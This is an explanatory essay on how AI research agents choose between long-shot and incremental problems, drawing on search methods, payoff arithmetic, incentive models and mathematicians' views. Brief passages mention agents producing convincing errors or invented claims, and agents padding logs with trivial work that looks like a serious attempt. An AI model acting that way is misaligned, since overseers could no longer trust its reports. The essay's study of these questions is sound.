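# How AI research agents should split effort between long shots and incremental problems

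## What research agents choose, and what makes a problem a long shot

A research agent is an AI system that proposes research ideas, runs experiments or writes proofs, and decides what to try next. It is usually a large language model plus a workflow, meaning the rules and software that determine what the model may try, keep and discard. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for every stage of research, from finding an idea and reading the literature to running code and drafting the paper. One system in the survey wrote complete papers for about $15 each, and another produced 100 papers in a continuous 228-hour run.

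Research at that price is cheap, but it still uses computing time, and people have to check the results. So someone, or some rule, must divide the effort among problems, partly by how ambitious they are. The agent will probably fail at some problems that would matter greatly if it solved them, and will probably get a small result from others. Science funders have long argued over how much human effort should go to each kind. With agents, a few lines of a workflow can set the split for thousands of experiments before anyone reviews it.

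### How agents decide what to try next

The simplest method in common use is a keep-or-discard loop. *autoresearch*, a small version published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), became the standard example. A human writes instructions in plain language, and the agent may edit only one file, which holds the code for a small language model and its training. It may not change the file that contains the data preparation and scoring. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and checks its validation bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text outside its training data (lower is better). If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and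 it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loop's success to its score, a single number that either fell or did not. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) classify the loop as greedy hill-climbing because it carries forward only the best version so far. This is a weakness. Suppose one change makes the model slightly worse, but a second change on top of it would make the model much better. The loop tests the first, gets a worse number and reverts, so it never reaches the second unless the agent happens to propose both together. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), whose agent follows the same rule, acknowledges that the rule is convenient but builds greedy hill-climbing into the research. The five-minute limit also filters out ideas that need an hour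 of training to show their worth.

Tree search keeps earlier versions of a solution available to the agent. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a tree in which each experiment is a node that records a hypothesis, the code that tested it, the logs, the score and the earlier experiment it built on. At every step the agent picks a node to build on, a hypothesis to test and an implementation, so it can return to a version it passed over fifty experiments ago. Of the moves that *MARS* (2026) lists, drafting a new solution from scratch is the one that introduces unlikely ideas; the others are improving a solution that works and debugging one that failed.

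Much then depends on how the agent picks which node to expand. Among the systems that Zou and colleagues compare, The AI Scientist v2 expands the node with the best score, while AIRA uses a formula that also favors branches it has rarely visited. Juneja and colleagues object that a score reflects both the quality of an idea and how well it was executed. Their example is an untuned Transformer (the design behind today's language models) that scores below an older design, the LSTM, on a task where tuning might reverse the order. A search that follows scores will keep refining the LSTM. Juneja and colleagues instead have a reasoning model read the logs and judge whether the idea failed or only the code did. Scores are probably more misleading for ambitious ideas, because their first versions tend to be rough.

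Both methods need an experiment that returns a score quickly. Much of biology has no such experiment, but a system can run a tournament among hypotheses instead. In Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a scientist supplies a research goal and one group of agents generates hypotheses. Another agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then stages debates between pairs of hypotheses and updates their Elo ratings. As in chess, beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Further agents combine and refine the leaders, and the scientist receives a final proposal. The tournament can compare ideas that would take months to test. But the ranking measures how well hypotheses do in debates judged by language models, and laboratory results come only afterwards.

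### Choosing a problem and choosing an experiment

In all these methods, someone has already set the goal. Karpathy's agent has great freedom in how it lowers its number, but it can't decide whether that number is worth lowering. Problem choice means deciding which question to work on, while experiment choice means deciding what to try next on a given question. *TastyBench*, a benchmark for AI research judgment, calls the first "strategic taste" (picking the mountain) and the second "tactical taste" (finding a way up). Research taste in general means judging, before results are in, which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

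Researchers have tested agents far more on experiment choice than on problem choice. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, reviews the main benchmarks for research agents and notes that each gives the agent its problem. Practice looks similar, since a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which Kanke cites, found no evidence that any of four frontier AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. Part of the reason is technical. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that a researcher has to choose a direction before any checkable objective exists, and without such an objective an iterative loop or tree search has nothing to optimize.

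*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: setting the research area, formulating and selecting a question within it, and selecting which outputs to report. In Fujimura's system, a human sets the area in a sentence or two, and the agent formulates and selects the question. It writes at least twelve candidates, rates each from 1 to 5 on seven scales, and selects by the total of five of them (impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability). Feasibility is rated but left out of the total. The agent must narrow and re-score any candidate that rates 2 or below on feasibility, but above that threshold, being easier doesn't improve a question's score. Adding feasibility to the total would make the same model choose more cautiously, so the choice of scoring rule is also a decision about how ambitious the agent should be.

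An agent can also be bold in one of the two kinds of choice and cautious in the other. It can attack a famous open problem by the most timid steps available, or try wild experiments on a dull problem. Telling an agent to "be bold" doesn't specify which kind of choice this applies to.

### What makes a problem a long shot

A long shot is a project with a low chance of success and a large payoff if it succeeds. An incremental problem is close to existing work and offers a high chance of a modest result. The payoff is the value of the result to whoever funds the work or to the world. It is a single number in examples, but in practice people disagree about it, sometimes for decades after the result is known.

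Risk here means uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, not danger to others. An attempt to prove a hard theorem may be very risky in this sense and endanger nobody. Risk also differs from novelty, which is how far an idea departs from earlier work. Attacking a century-old conjecture with standard tools is risky but not very novel, while running a routine analysis on a kind of data that nobody has examined before may be novel and almost certain to produce something. People often confuse the two, and a scoring rule that rewards novelty in order to encourage ambition may encourage odd but easy projects instead.

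A long shot also needs a large potential payoff. A project with one chance in a hundred and a small payoff is just a bad project. Long shots remain worth considering because research payoffs are believed to be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. The usual mathematical model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a payoff exceeds some value *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. With α at about 1.16, the best 20% of projects account for 80% of all value, and the best 1% for just over half. When α is 1 or less, the expected payoff is infinite, and the average payoff of past projects never converges, however many there are. With payoffs like these, missing one great success can be a greater loss than wasting a hundred projects.

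It makes more sense to judge a long shot as part of a portfolio, the set of projects that one budget pays for, than on its own. A portfolio can do well even if most of its projects fail, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. Fifty proof attempts that rely on the same lemma, for example, will all fail if that lemma is false.

Exploration means spending effort to learn about untried options, and exploitation means spending it on the best option known so far. In the classic account, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March argued that exploitation brings sooner and more certain returns, so an organisation that learns from feedback tends to drift towards it, which harms the organisation in the long run. The designers of some agent workflows set the balance by hand. OpenEvolve, one of the systems that Zou and colleagues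 describe, keeps a population of programs and generates new ones from them. It draws 70% of the parent programs from an archive of the best, 20% at random, and 10% in proportion to their scores.

Exploration and long shots overlap, but a ten-minute pilot of a modest idea is exploration without being a long shot. An agent that puts a whole year's budget into one unlikely proof, with no intermediate result that could change the plan, is taking a long shot and learns little until the end.

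### A worked example

Suppose that every project costs 1 unit of budget. An incremental project yields 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. A long shot yields 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The expected yield of a project is its payoff multiplied by its probability:

- incremental: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- long shot: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0

The long shot therefore yields a quarter more on average, but its outcomes vary far more. The standard deviation of the yield, which measures how far single outcomes typically fall from the average, is 0.4 for an incremental project and almost 10 for a long shot.

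If the projects are independent, the chance that *n* long shots all fail is 0.99 raised to the power *n*. For 20 projects that is 82%, and for 200 it is still 13%. An even chance of at least one success takes 69 long shots. The table compares a budget spent entirely on long shots with the same budget spent entirely on incremental work.

| Projects | Expected yield, incremental | Expected yield, long shots | Chance that every long shot fails | Chance that long shots end ahead |
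|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 82% | 18% |
| 200 | 160 | 200 | 13% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | under 0.01% | about 72% |

After 20 projects, the better policy looks worse more than four times out of five. After 200, it is behind two times in five, because a single success brings in only 100 while the incremental portfolio has collected about 160. After 1,000, it is still behind more than a quarter of the time. A manager who reviews results every 20 projects will usually cancel the better policy.

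The same arithmetic makes bad policies hard to detect. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the long shots have a 1% chance each and that they have none. After 20 failures in a row, the reviewer should put the probability that they are hopeless at only 55%. After 200 failures, it should be 88%. Telling an impatient funder to allow more time is correct if each long shot has a 1% chance and an expensive mistake if they are hopeless, but the record looks the same in both cases for a long time.

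The comparison is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated chance of success. If the true chance is 0.7% rather than 1%, the long shot yields 0.7 on average, less than the incremental project. The two break even at 0.8%, and telling 0.8% from 1% by track record alone would take roughly 10,000 attempts. No human laboratory could make that many, but a large group of agents might, on problems where each attempt takes little compute and a computer can check the answer. However, attempts by copies of one model may be far from independent.

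The example simplifies in ways that matter later. It gives failures no value, although a failed attempt may teach something. It caps the value of a success at 100, which is less extreme than a heavy tail. It also makes the agent put full effort into each project before learning anything, whereas a real agent can often stop early. Most importantly, it assumes the probabilities are known, but nobody knows them in research.

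People who accept this arithmetic still give three different answers about what agents should do. The first is to give long shots a larger share, because little is lost when an agent fails and the rare successes carry most of the value. This works only if value really is that uneven and someone can tell long shots with a 1% chance of success from the many with none. The second is to keep agents on tractable problems, where people can check the results, and leave the ambitious choices to people. This assumes that people choose better than agents do, and that agents left with hard problems waste effort or produce convincing errors. The third is to adjust the share according to the evidence and the remaining budget instead of fixing it in advance, which works only if early results help predict eventual success.

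Evidence could help settle several of these disagreements. Funders have run programmes that tolerate failure, and the results bear on whether that tolerance is worthwhile. Novelty metrics, which are computed from citations or text, may or may not identify the long shots worth backing. For agents themselves, the open questions are whether and why they favour incremental work, how well they do on hard problems, how well they judge an idea before testing it, and whether training can change how willing they are to take risks.

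## The case for giving long shots a larger share

The argument for long shots begins with the claim that the value of science depends on its best work. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes the blog Experimental History, separates weak-link problems, in which the overall result depends on the worst parts, from strong-link problems, in which it depends on the best. Food safety is a weak-link problem, so inspectors are right to concentrate on the worst producers. Music is a strong-link problem, because listeners play the songs they love and ignore the rest. Mastroianni counts science as strong-link. Discarded theories such as phlogiston and the luminiferous ether did little lasting harm, while theories that explained the world better stayed in use.

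This goes further than saying that payoffs are heavy-tailed. Enough small results can outweigh a great one if their values add up, but not if only the best result counts. In the worked example above, 200 long shots have a higher total yield than 200 incremental projects about 60% of the time. They produce the best single result 87% of the time, because any successful long shot is worth 100 and the best incremental result is worth 1.

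Mastroianni complains that scientists treat science as a weak-link problem. Reviewers screen papers and grant proposals to keep out bad work, and they are less likely to approve anything novel or risky. This screening removes some of the best work along with the worst, and nobody notices the great studies that were never funded. A workflow that discards every idea with a poor first score filters ideas the same way.

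The essay's evidence is thin, though. Much of it comes from Nobel laureates who doubt that they, or others like them, could do their prize-winning work today. Sydney Brenner says this of Fred Sanger, who published little of importance between 1952 and 1967. Sanger succeeded after that gap, but the essay leaves out scientists who published little for fifteen years and then found nothing. One reader also objected in the comments that people use a lot of research to answer small practical questions. A doctor choosing a common drug needs the ordinary study of that drug to be sound. Agents make this objection more serious because they can produce papers in bulk, and bad research is harmless only if people can easily ignore it. The strong-link argument is most convincing where results are easy to check, as with proofs that a computer can verify.

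Even scientists who accept the argument may have good reason not to act on it. At the odds in the worked example, a scientist who spends a career on 20 long shots will probably see none of them succeed, while a funder who backs 50 such scientists is almost certain to see some successes. The funder should therefore want scientists to take risks that each of them sensibly declines. Someone who runs a thousand agents is in the funder's position, and the agents don't have careers that failure could damage.

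### Why scientists play safe

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses a contracting model to explain why funders can't remove the problem by paying scientists the same whether or not their projects succeed. Economists developed such models to study employers who can't see how hard their employees work. In this case, the employer is the scientific community as a whole, which rewards scientists with jobs, funding and prestige.

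Each scientist chooses a level of risk, *r*, and a level of effort, *e*, both between 0 and 1. Risk is the chance that the project yields nothing publishable even at full effort. Riskier projects are worth more when they succeed. Effort improves the odds of success but reduces the scientist's leisure. Risk has no direct drawback of its own, but scientists dislike gambling with their livelihoods. The community sees only what they publish, so it has to base rewards on that.

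In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*) and the average value of a published result is *r*. Average output is therefore

*e* × *r* × (1 − *r*)

At full effort, average output peaks at 0.25 when *r* = 0.5, where half of all projects fail. A cautious project with *r* = 0.2 succeeds four times in five but yields only 0.16 on average.

If the community could see everything, it would ask for full effort and *r* = 0.5, and pay each scientist 0.25 regardless of the result, because any failure would clearly be bad luck. When effort is hidden, a scientist on a flat wage can do nothing and blame bad luck. The community therefore has to pay more for a publication than for a failure, which makes risky projects less attractive. A failed project may be a sign of either risk-taking or idleness, so the community can't punish idleness without also punishing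 risk.

Very large rewards for great discoveries would restore the incentive, but they would leave many scientists with very little. Since scientists largely set their own reward rules, they choose less unequal rewards. In the example, average output falls by nearly a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.203, but the scientists are happier than they would be under rules that maximised output.

The size of that loss depends on numbers that Gross and Bergstrom chose for illustration. Their proof that scientists take too little risk covers only the case in which effort affects only the chance of publication. For a more realistic case, they give a numerical example in which scientists also take too little risk. All the scientists in the model are alike, and each attempts a single project. Still, the model offers a plausible reason why funders keep asking for bold proposals and receiving safe ones.

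*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) adds time by giving a worker two periods. In each, the worker can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the familiar one. Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and a success would raise the estimate for the new method to 70%. A worker who keeps the whole payoff should try the new method even if its initial estimated chance is only 42%, because if it succeeds in the first period, the worker can use it again in the second.

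When an employer can't see whether a worker used a familiar method or tried a new one, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success and rewards later success. This is because early success is more likely to come from the familiar method. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for early failure, which is then better evidence of exploration than two successes. A worker who fails both times can end up earning more than one who succeeds and then fails. The employer also has to commit to these terms in advance, because a series of short contracts makes exploration more expensive to encourage, and sometimes impossible.

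Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which pay of this kind encouraged innovation. A comparison of biomedical scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with others on ordinary US government grants also suggests that such incentives encourage innovation.

### Which causes of caution agents lack

Several of these assumptions don't hold for agents. An agent gives up no leisure when it works harder, because the operator pays for the computing time. Manso notes that if the worker gives up nothing by using either method, the conflict of interest disappears and the employer only has to work out which method is worth trying. Agents also have no livelihood to protect. In Gross and Bergstrom's example, a worker paid in proportion to the value of the results, who cared only about average pay, would choose *r* = 0.5 without special encouragement.

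Researchers avoid long shots mainly because others can't see their effort, so a failure can look like idleness. Gross and Bergstrom find that if the community can see effort, it can get the most productive level of risk even when nobody can see how risky the projects were. The operator of a research agent can log every experiment, code change and hour of computing, so that a failed run can be distinguished from a lack of work.

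However, the model counts only work that improves the odds as effort, and a log also records work that doesn't. An agent can spend a thousand hours of computing on trivial variations of a broken approach, and a summary of its log will look much like the summary of a serious attempt. Someone competent has to read the details. That is easier than watching a scientist think, but it still takes work, and the amount grows with the number of agents.

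Career pressure on the people who manage AI agents can also discourage long shots. Gross and Bergstrom note that academic supervisors mostly reward researchers according to what the wider community thinks of their output. A research manager who spends a quarter's computing budget on long shots and has nothing to show for it is in much the same position as the scientist in the model, and may tell the agents to avoid risky projects. Agents may also be cautious from the start if their training rewarded quick, certain success. Workflows can add to this caution. The keep-or-discard loop closely resembles a series of five-minute contracts that each reward only immediate success, and Manso finds that exploration is hardest to encourage under such contracts.

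Agents have an advantage over Manso's single worker because they can all use what one of them discovers. For this reason, Manso observes, a team should sacrifice more to explore than an individual would. If a hundred agents faced the choice in the example above, one could try the new method first and the rest could adopt it if it worked. The attempt would then be worthwhile even if its initial chance of success were only about 2.4%, compared with 42% for a worker alone. This assumes that a success would still raise the estimate to 70% and that the other agents can use the discovery. A better way to train models might meet both conditions, but a proof that settles one isolated question probably wouldn't.

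### AI that looks where people don't

People also leave good ideas untried because they all look in the same places. James Evans, a sociologist and data scientist at the University of Chicago, has applied this point directly to AI. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) treat a discovery as a new link between concepts. No one can make that link until they know enough about both fields to imagine it, and scientists tend to crowd into topics that are already popular.

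Sourati and Evans's system takes account of which scientists work on what. It can predict the links that people are likely to find next, or it can search for promising links that few people are in a position to see. Sourati and Evans call the second kind of prediction "alien" and report that these predictions outperform published discoveries. According to the University of Chicago's *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, people rarely make these discoveries, or make them only many years later. The article's likely explanation for their higher average quality is that scientists get everything they can from one approach before they try another.

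*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls this kind of system a "cultural alien" because its hypotheses are unfamiliar but scientists can still understand them. In the University of Chicago podcast episode *Are we making AI too human*, Evans goes further and calls for "cognitive aliens" that think differently from us. He argues that developers are training AI to think too much like people, which risks narrowing science.

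This work supports pursuing novel ideas more directly than it supports taking risks. If the alien hypotheses are better on average, people have overlooked ideas that even a cautious funder should want. The system in this work was also built to avoid hypotheses that people are likely to pursue. Most research agents are instead language models trained on what people wrote, so they may favor the same hypotheses as people do, even though they have no career reasons to.

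### How a bold discovery helps later researchers

Carnehl and Schneider (2024) argue in *A Quest for Knowledge* that a bold discovery can, beyond its own payoff, make later projects more productive. In their model, all possible questions lie along a line, with similar questions close together. The answers follow a random path, so a known answer is a better guide to nearby questions than to distant ones. Beyond the last known answer, uncertainty (measured as a variance) grows in proportion to the distance from it. Uncertainty is lower between two known answers, because both provide information. Society acts on its best guess about a question only if the uncertainty is below some limit, *q*.

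With *q* set to 1, the most valuable single step beyond the frontier has a length of 3 and is worth 1.5. A shorter step helps with too few new questions, and a longer one leaves a gap in which the guesses are too vague to use. A moonshot, meaning a discovery further out than is immediately best, is worth less at first, about 1.15 at a distance of 6. But if the next researcher answers the question halfway along the gap, the whole stretch becomes worth 3. That second discovery also has a lower cost than a step of 3 into unexplored territory, because the uncertainty is 1.5 instead of 3, and in the model halving the uncertainty halves the cost for the same chance of success.

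Two ordinary steps of 3 would also end up worth 3 and would be worth more along the way, so the moonshot has no advantage if research takes no resources. It has an advantage when research does take resources, because researchers then take steps shorter than 3 and fail too often, and those rewarded only for immediate value never go further than 3. A moonshot of the right size gives the next researcher an easier and more useful question, so progress is less likely to stop.

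Carnehl and Schneider prove that a planner should launch a moonshot only if the planner is patient and research costs are intermediate. If costs are very high, the researchers who should fill the gap between the moonshot and existing knowledge will probably fail. A moonshot extremely far from existing knowledge doesn't help either, because the discovery is too remote to guide anyone. Carnehl and Schneider present their model as a complement to *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, in which Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015) simulated how risk-taking speeds up the growth of knowledge. The simulation built on evidence from biomedical chemistry that conservative research strategies are more common than risky ones.

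Cheap agents can strengthen or weaken this argument for long shots. Where research used to be too expensive for anyone to follow up a bold discovery, lower costs make long shots more attractive, but the reason for them disappears once research is almost free. In *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, Gans (2026) works through a two-period version without research costs and finds that a planner would never push far ahead and then return to fill the gap. The argument should therefore hold for longer in biology, where laboratory work stays expensive, than in areas of mathematics where an attempt needs only computing time.

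The main result also leaves out most of the risk of a long shot. It assumes the planner can direct the first researcher freely, so the moonshot can be made certain to succeed. Carnehl and Schneider report that numerical versions that drop this assumption lead to the same conclusion, but a moonshot that fails still opens no gap for anyone to fill. Even a successful one is worth little without followers. When the planner can intervene only rarely and moonshots are of moderate length, finishing a gap that researchers have failed to fill is a better use of a new opportunity than opening another. An operator who sent every agent on a moonshot would lose most of the benefit, so the model supports giving long shots a larger share of the budget, but not all of it.

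The researchers in the model are identical and ignore earlier failures, so once one gets stuck, all the later ones get stuck in the same place. Copies of one AI model that don't use each other's logs would behave in much the same way.

Gans, in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, extends this kind of model to AI and finds that AI may make human scientists less ambitious. AI tools for scientists make work within established fields easier, which draws scientists to it. AI that helps decision-makers apply knowledge can have a similar effect when its ability is moderate, because scientists choose questions within its range. Only much more advanced AI of this second kind clearly leads them towards more novel work. If scientists do drift towards safer questions, the case for giving agents some of the distant ones is stronger.

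### What happens when developers copy the winners

Whatever operators intend, developers will copy the agents that seem to do well and drop the others. O'Connor (2019) simulated a similar process among human laboratories in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*. The simulation starts with 100 labs, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. Labs earn credit for successful projects. In every round, the oldest lab in a random sample closes, and the lab with the most credit in another sample produces a successor that works the same way.

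Risk-taking labs often survive despite their high failure rate. A conservative lab succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1 unit of credit for each success, so it averages 0.8 units per round. In one of O'Connor's settings, a risky success earns 5 units, and each risk-taking lab has its own fixed chance of success, which is never above 18%. The average risk-taking lab then earns only about 0.25 units per round, but the best ones average 0.9, more than any conservative lab, and the best labs produce the successors. Stiffer competition favours the risk-takers further, because only labs at the very top get copied.

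The result changes when success is hard to pass on. An economist who models household bargaining can teach a student to build more such models, but Einstein's students couldn't be expected to repeat his discoveries. When O'Connor gives each new risk-taking lab a fresh chance of success instead of letting it inherit its parent lab's, conservative labs tend to take over. She offers this as a possible explanation for why science is conservative.

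A copied agent inherits far more than a student does, since it has the same model, instructions and workflow. If the original agent succeeded because of a general ability, the copy has that ability too, and selection should favour bold agents. But if the original was just lucky, its copy is no better than any other agent, and the copy's next twenty long shots will probably all fail. Developers can find out whether the success came from ability or luck by running the original agent on new problems.

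Developers also need to be careful about how they choose the best agent. Suppose 100 agents work on incremental projects and another 100 work on long shots, with 20 projects each and the payoffs of the earlier example. A developer who compares one agent from each group will usually prefer the incremental one, while a developer who looks for the best of all 200 will almost certainly choose one that took long shots. If each long shot had a 0.1% chance of success instead of 1%, it would yield only 0.1 on average, against 0.8 for an incremental project, but there would still be an 86% chance that the top agent was one that had taken long shots. To learn whether taking long shots was worthwhile, the developer would have to add up the results of all 100 agents that tried it.

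## The case for agents working on tractable problems while people choose the ambitious ones

An operator can accept that a few great results account for most of the value of science and still keep agents on modest problems. Agents cost little to run, don't tire, and can run as thousands of copies at once, so they can work through long lists of questions that no scientist has time for. Scientists have little time to judge which problems are worth attempting or to check the results. On this view, agents should produce many results that are easy to check, and people should decide which ambitious problems deserve a serious attempt.

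### Working through long lists

The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argued for a similar division of labour in March 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth, and that mathematics has concentrated on deep problems because people can't do breadth (*Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*). Tao wanted mathematicians to put much more effort into drawing up broad classes of problems. Moderately competent agents would make the easy observations across a whole field, and experts would then work on the "islands of difficulty" that remained. People would also keep working on the deep, important problems.

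One of Tao's examples was a list of about 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had by then helped solve about 50 of them. Almost all of the 50 had practically no literature, because Erdős had mentioned them once or twice and at most a few people had tried them casually. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of open problems for testing AI, offers an explanation for such successes. Mathematicians specialise so heavily that they leave many gaps between the things they know, and AI had until then advanced by filling them with existing techniques.

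Agents also save a lot of time on problems that people have studied. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one result in a few months. The team members weren't experts in many of the fields, and they took a day or two.

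Tao put AI's success rate on any given Erdős problem at only 1% or 2% in systematic tests. Few people would work at those odds on problems of moderate interest, but an agent can try hundreds. Repeating the exercise gains little, though. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the list, and they had produced only minor observations and a few solutions already in the literature. In his account, models solve the problems within their reach and then make no more progress until a better model arrives. An operator should therefore return to the list when the models improve.

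Tao also saw long lists of problems as a way to compare methods. Mathematicians have intuitions about which of two methods works better, but they have hardly ever tested the methods on a thousand problems. Agents could run such tests, so a moderate problem would have value beyond its answer, and even a failed attempt would provide useful data.

### After the proofs of autumn 2026

In March, Tao expected that AI might solve some of the most prestigious problems by luck, through an approach that everyone else had missed, but still thought that people working with AI would get further on them than AI working alone. Evidence against this view soon followed. In August, Tao (2026) reported in *Mathematics in the age of AI* on the second round of First Proof, a test of ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online. Referees passed at least one AI solution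 to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was much harder. On 3 September, Tao called a mainly AI-generated solution "increasingly realistic" in a post reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he and a colleague had done, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists issued a declaration accepting that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

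Tao's argument for a division of labour now depends less on what agents can't solve. On 8 September, Tao (2026) wrote that identifying a promising problem is now the scarce resource. Tao's slides for an October lecture, *Math 2.0* (2026), add that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation. They also describe AI as far weaker on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

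"Leave the ambitious problems to people" could mean that people should do the work because agents can't, and the Navier–Stokes proof is a serious counterexample to that claim. It could also mean that people should choose the problems and may then set agents to work on them. The proof is no objection to this second reading, because mathematicians had put Navier–Stokes on the list of Millennium Prize problems long before any agent attempted it.

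The other half of the rule, giving agents the tractable problems, has become harder to apply. Tao sees no clear line between the problems AI can solve and those it can't, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because AI companies don't disclose their failures. An operator therefore has to find out which problems are tractable by having agents try them.

Tao has also become more worried about agents clearing lists of problems, and warned that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). According to the medallists' declaration, mathematicians would lose problems that supervisors suggest to students mainly to develop their skills, and famous problems that serve as landmarks for measuring how well people understand a field. Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a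 huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions. Operators could avoid much of this harm by keeping to neglected problems, such as the Erdős problems with no literature, but that would leave agents with fewer useful moderate problems than the long lists suggest.

### Why checking sets the limit

The argument that ideas are hard to check applies however capable agents become. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas abundant while testing them remains slow and costly. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When given the problem in 2024, the agent Co-Scientist produced five possible explanations in two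 days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. It could have saved the team years of looking for the right hypothesis, but Penadés only knew the top answer was correct because the team had already done the laboratory work.

Automated laboratories will help, but they are expensive and suit only some fields, and cells grow no faster when an agent proposes the experiment. Google DeepMind therefore expects the gap between ideas and validation to keep widening in most disciplines.

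When attempts take very few resources and checking time is the main constraint, an operator should compare projects by their expected value per hour of checking. In the worked example from the first section, an incremental project yields 0.8 on average and a long shot yields 1.0. Suppose a small result takes one hour to check, a claimed breakthrough takes ten, and every attempt, including the failures, produces a result that looks finished. The incremental project then yields 0.8 per hour of checking, and the long shot yields only 0.1.

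An agent's failed work will probably look finished. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output, and finding it can take a scientist with deep expertise. Google DeepMind also says that agents tuned to be cautious drift towards what is already known, while those tuned to be original go wrong more often.

This argument supports giving agents problems whose solutions are easy to check, which aren't always the modest ones. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quotes Tao's rule of thumb that the amount of automation people can put to good use is roughly proportional to how strict their verification is. A computer can check a formal proof of a famous conjecture as reliably as a formal proof of a minor lemma. In mathematics, limited capacity for checking is therefore a reason to ask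 agents for formal proofs, but only a weak reason to keep them away from hard problems. It is a much better reason for caution in biology, where a bold hypothesis may take years of experiments to test.

### Why people would keep the ambitious choices

A computer can check a proof, but not whether the problem was worth choosing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and choosing a research problem is a very open-ended task. Tao told Patel that whether an idea turns out to be fruitful depends on what later scientists and the wider culture do with it, so developers may never be able to train this judgment by rewarding right answers. Copernicus's model of the planets was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been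 adjusting for a thousand years, so a keep-or-discard loop that scored theories on accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If mathematicians only answered requests, the people making those requests would ask the wrong questions. This is a good reason for people to follow the agents' work closely, because they will get worse at choosing problems if they stop. If agents do all the moderately hard work that used to train researchers, the division of labour could leave people less able to choose the ambitious problems.

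People also have to answer for the budget. A public funder may have to explain why it paid for work on one disease rather than another, and an agent's forecast of success doesn't settle which disease matters more. Google DeepMind suggests that agents may push funders to estimate the data and computing needed for progress on specific problems. Those estimates would give funders better figures, but they would still have to decide how much each problem is worth. Narayanan argues that if AI takes over every task people can specify, people will still do the work between tasks that is hard to formalise. Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the whole process.

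Current practice fits this view. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that the four frontier labs relied on agents for budget decisions, which matches its finding about research agendas. AI labs have the best access to strong agents and good reasons to use them, so it is informative if they still leave these decisions to people. But this wouldn't show that people make the decisions better, because managers may not want to give up authority or may not have tested the alternative yet.

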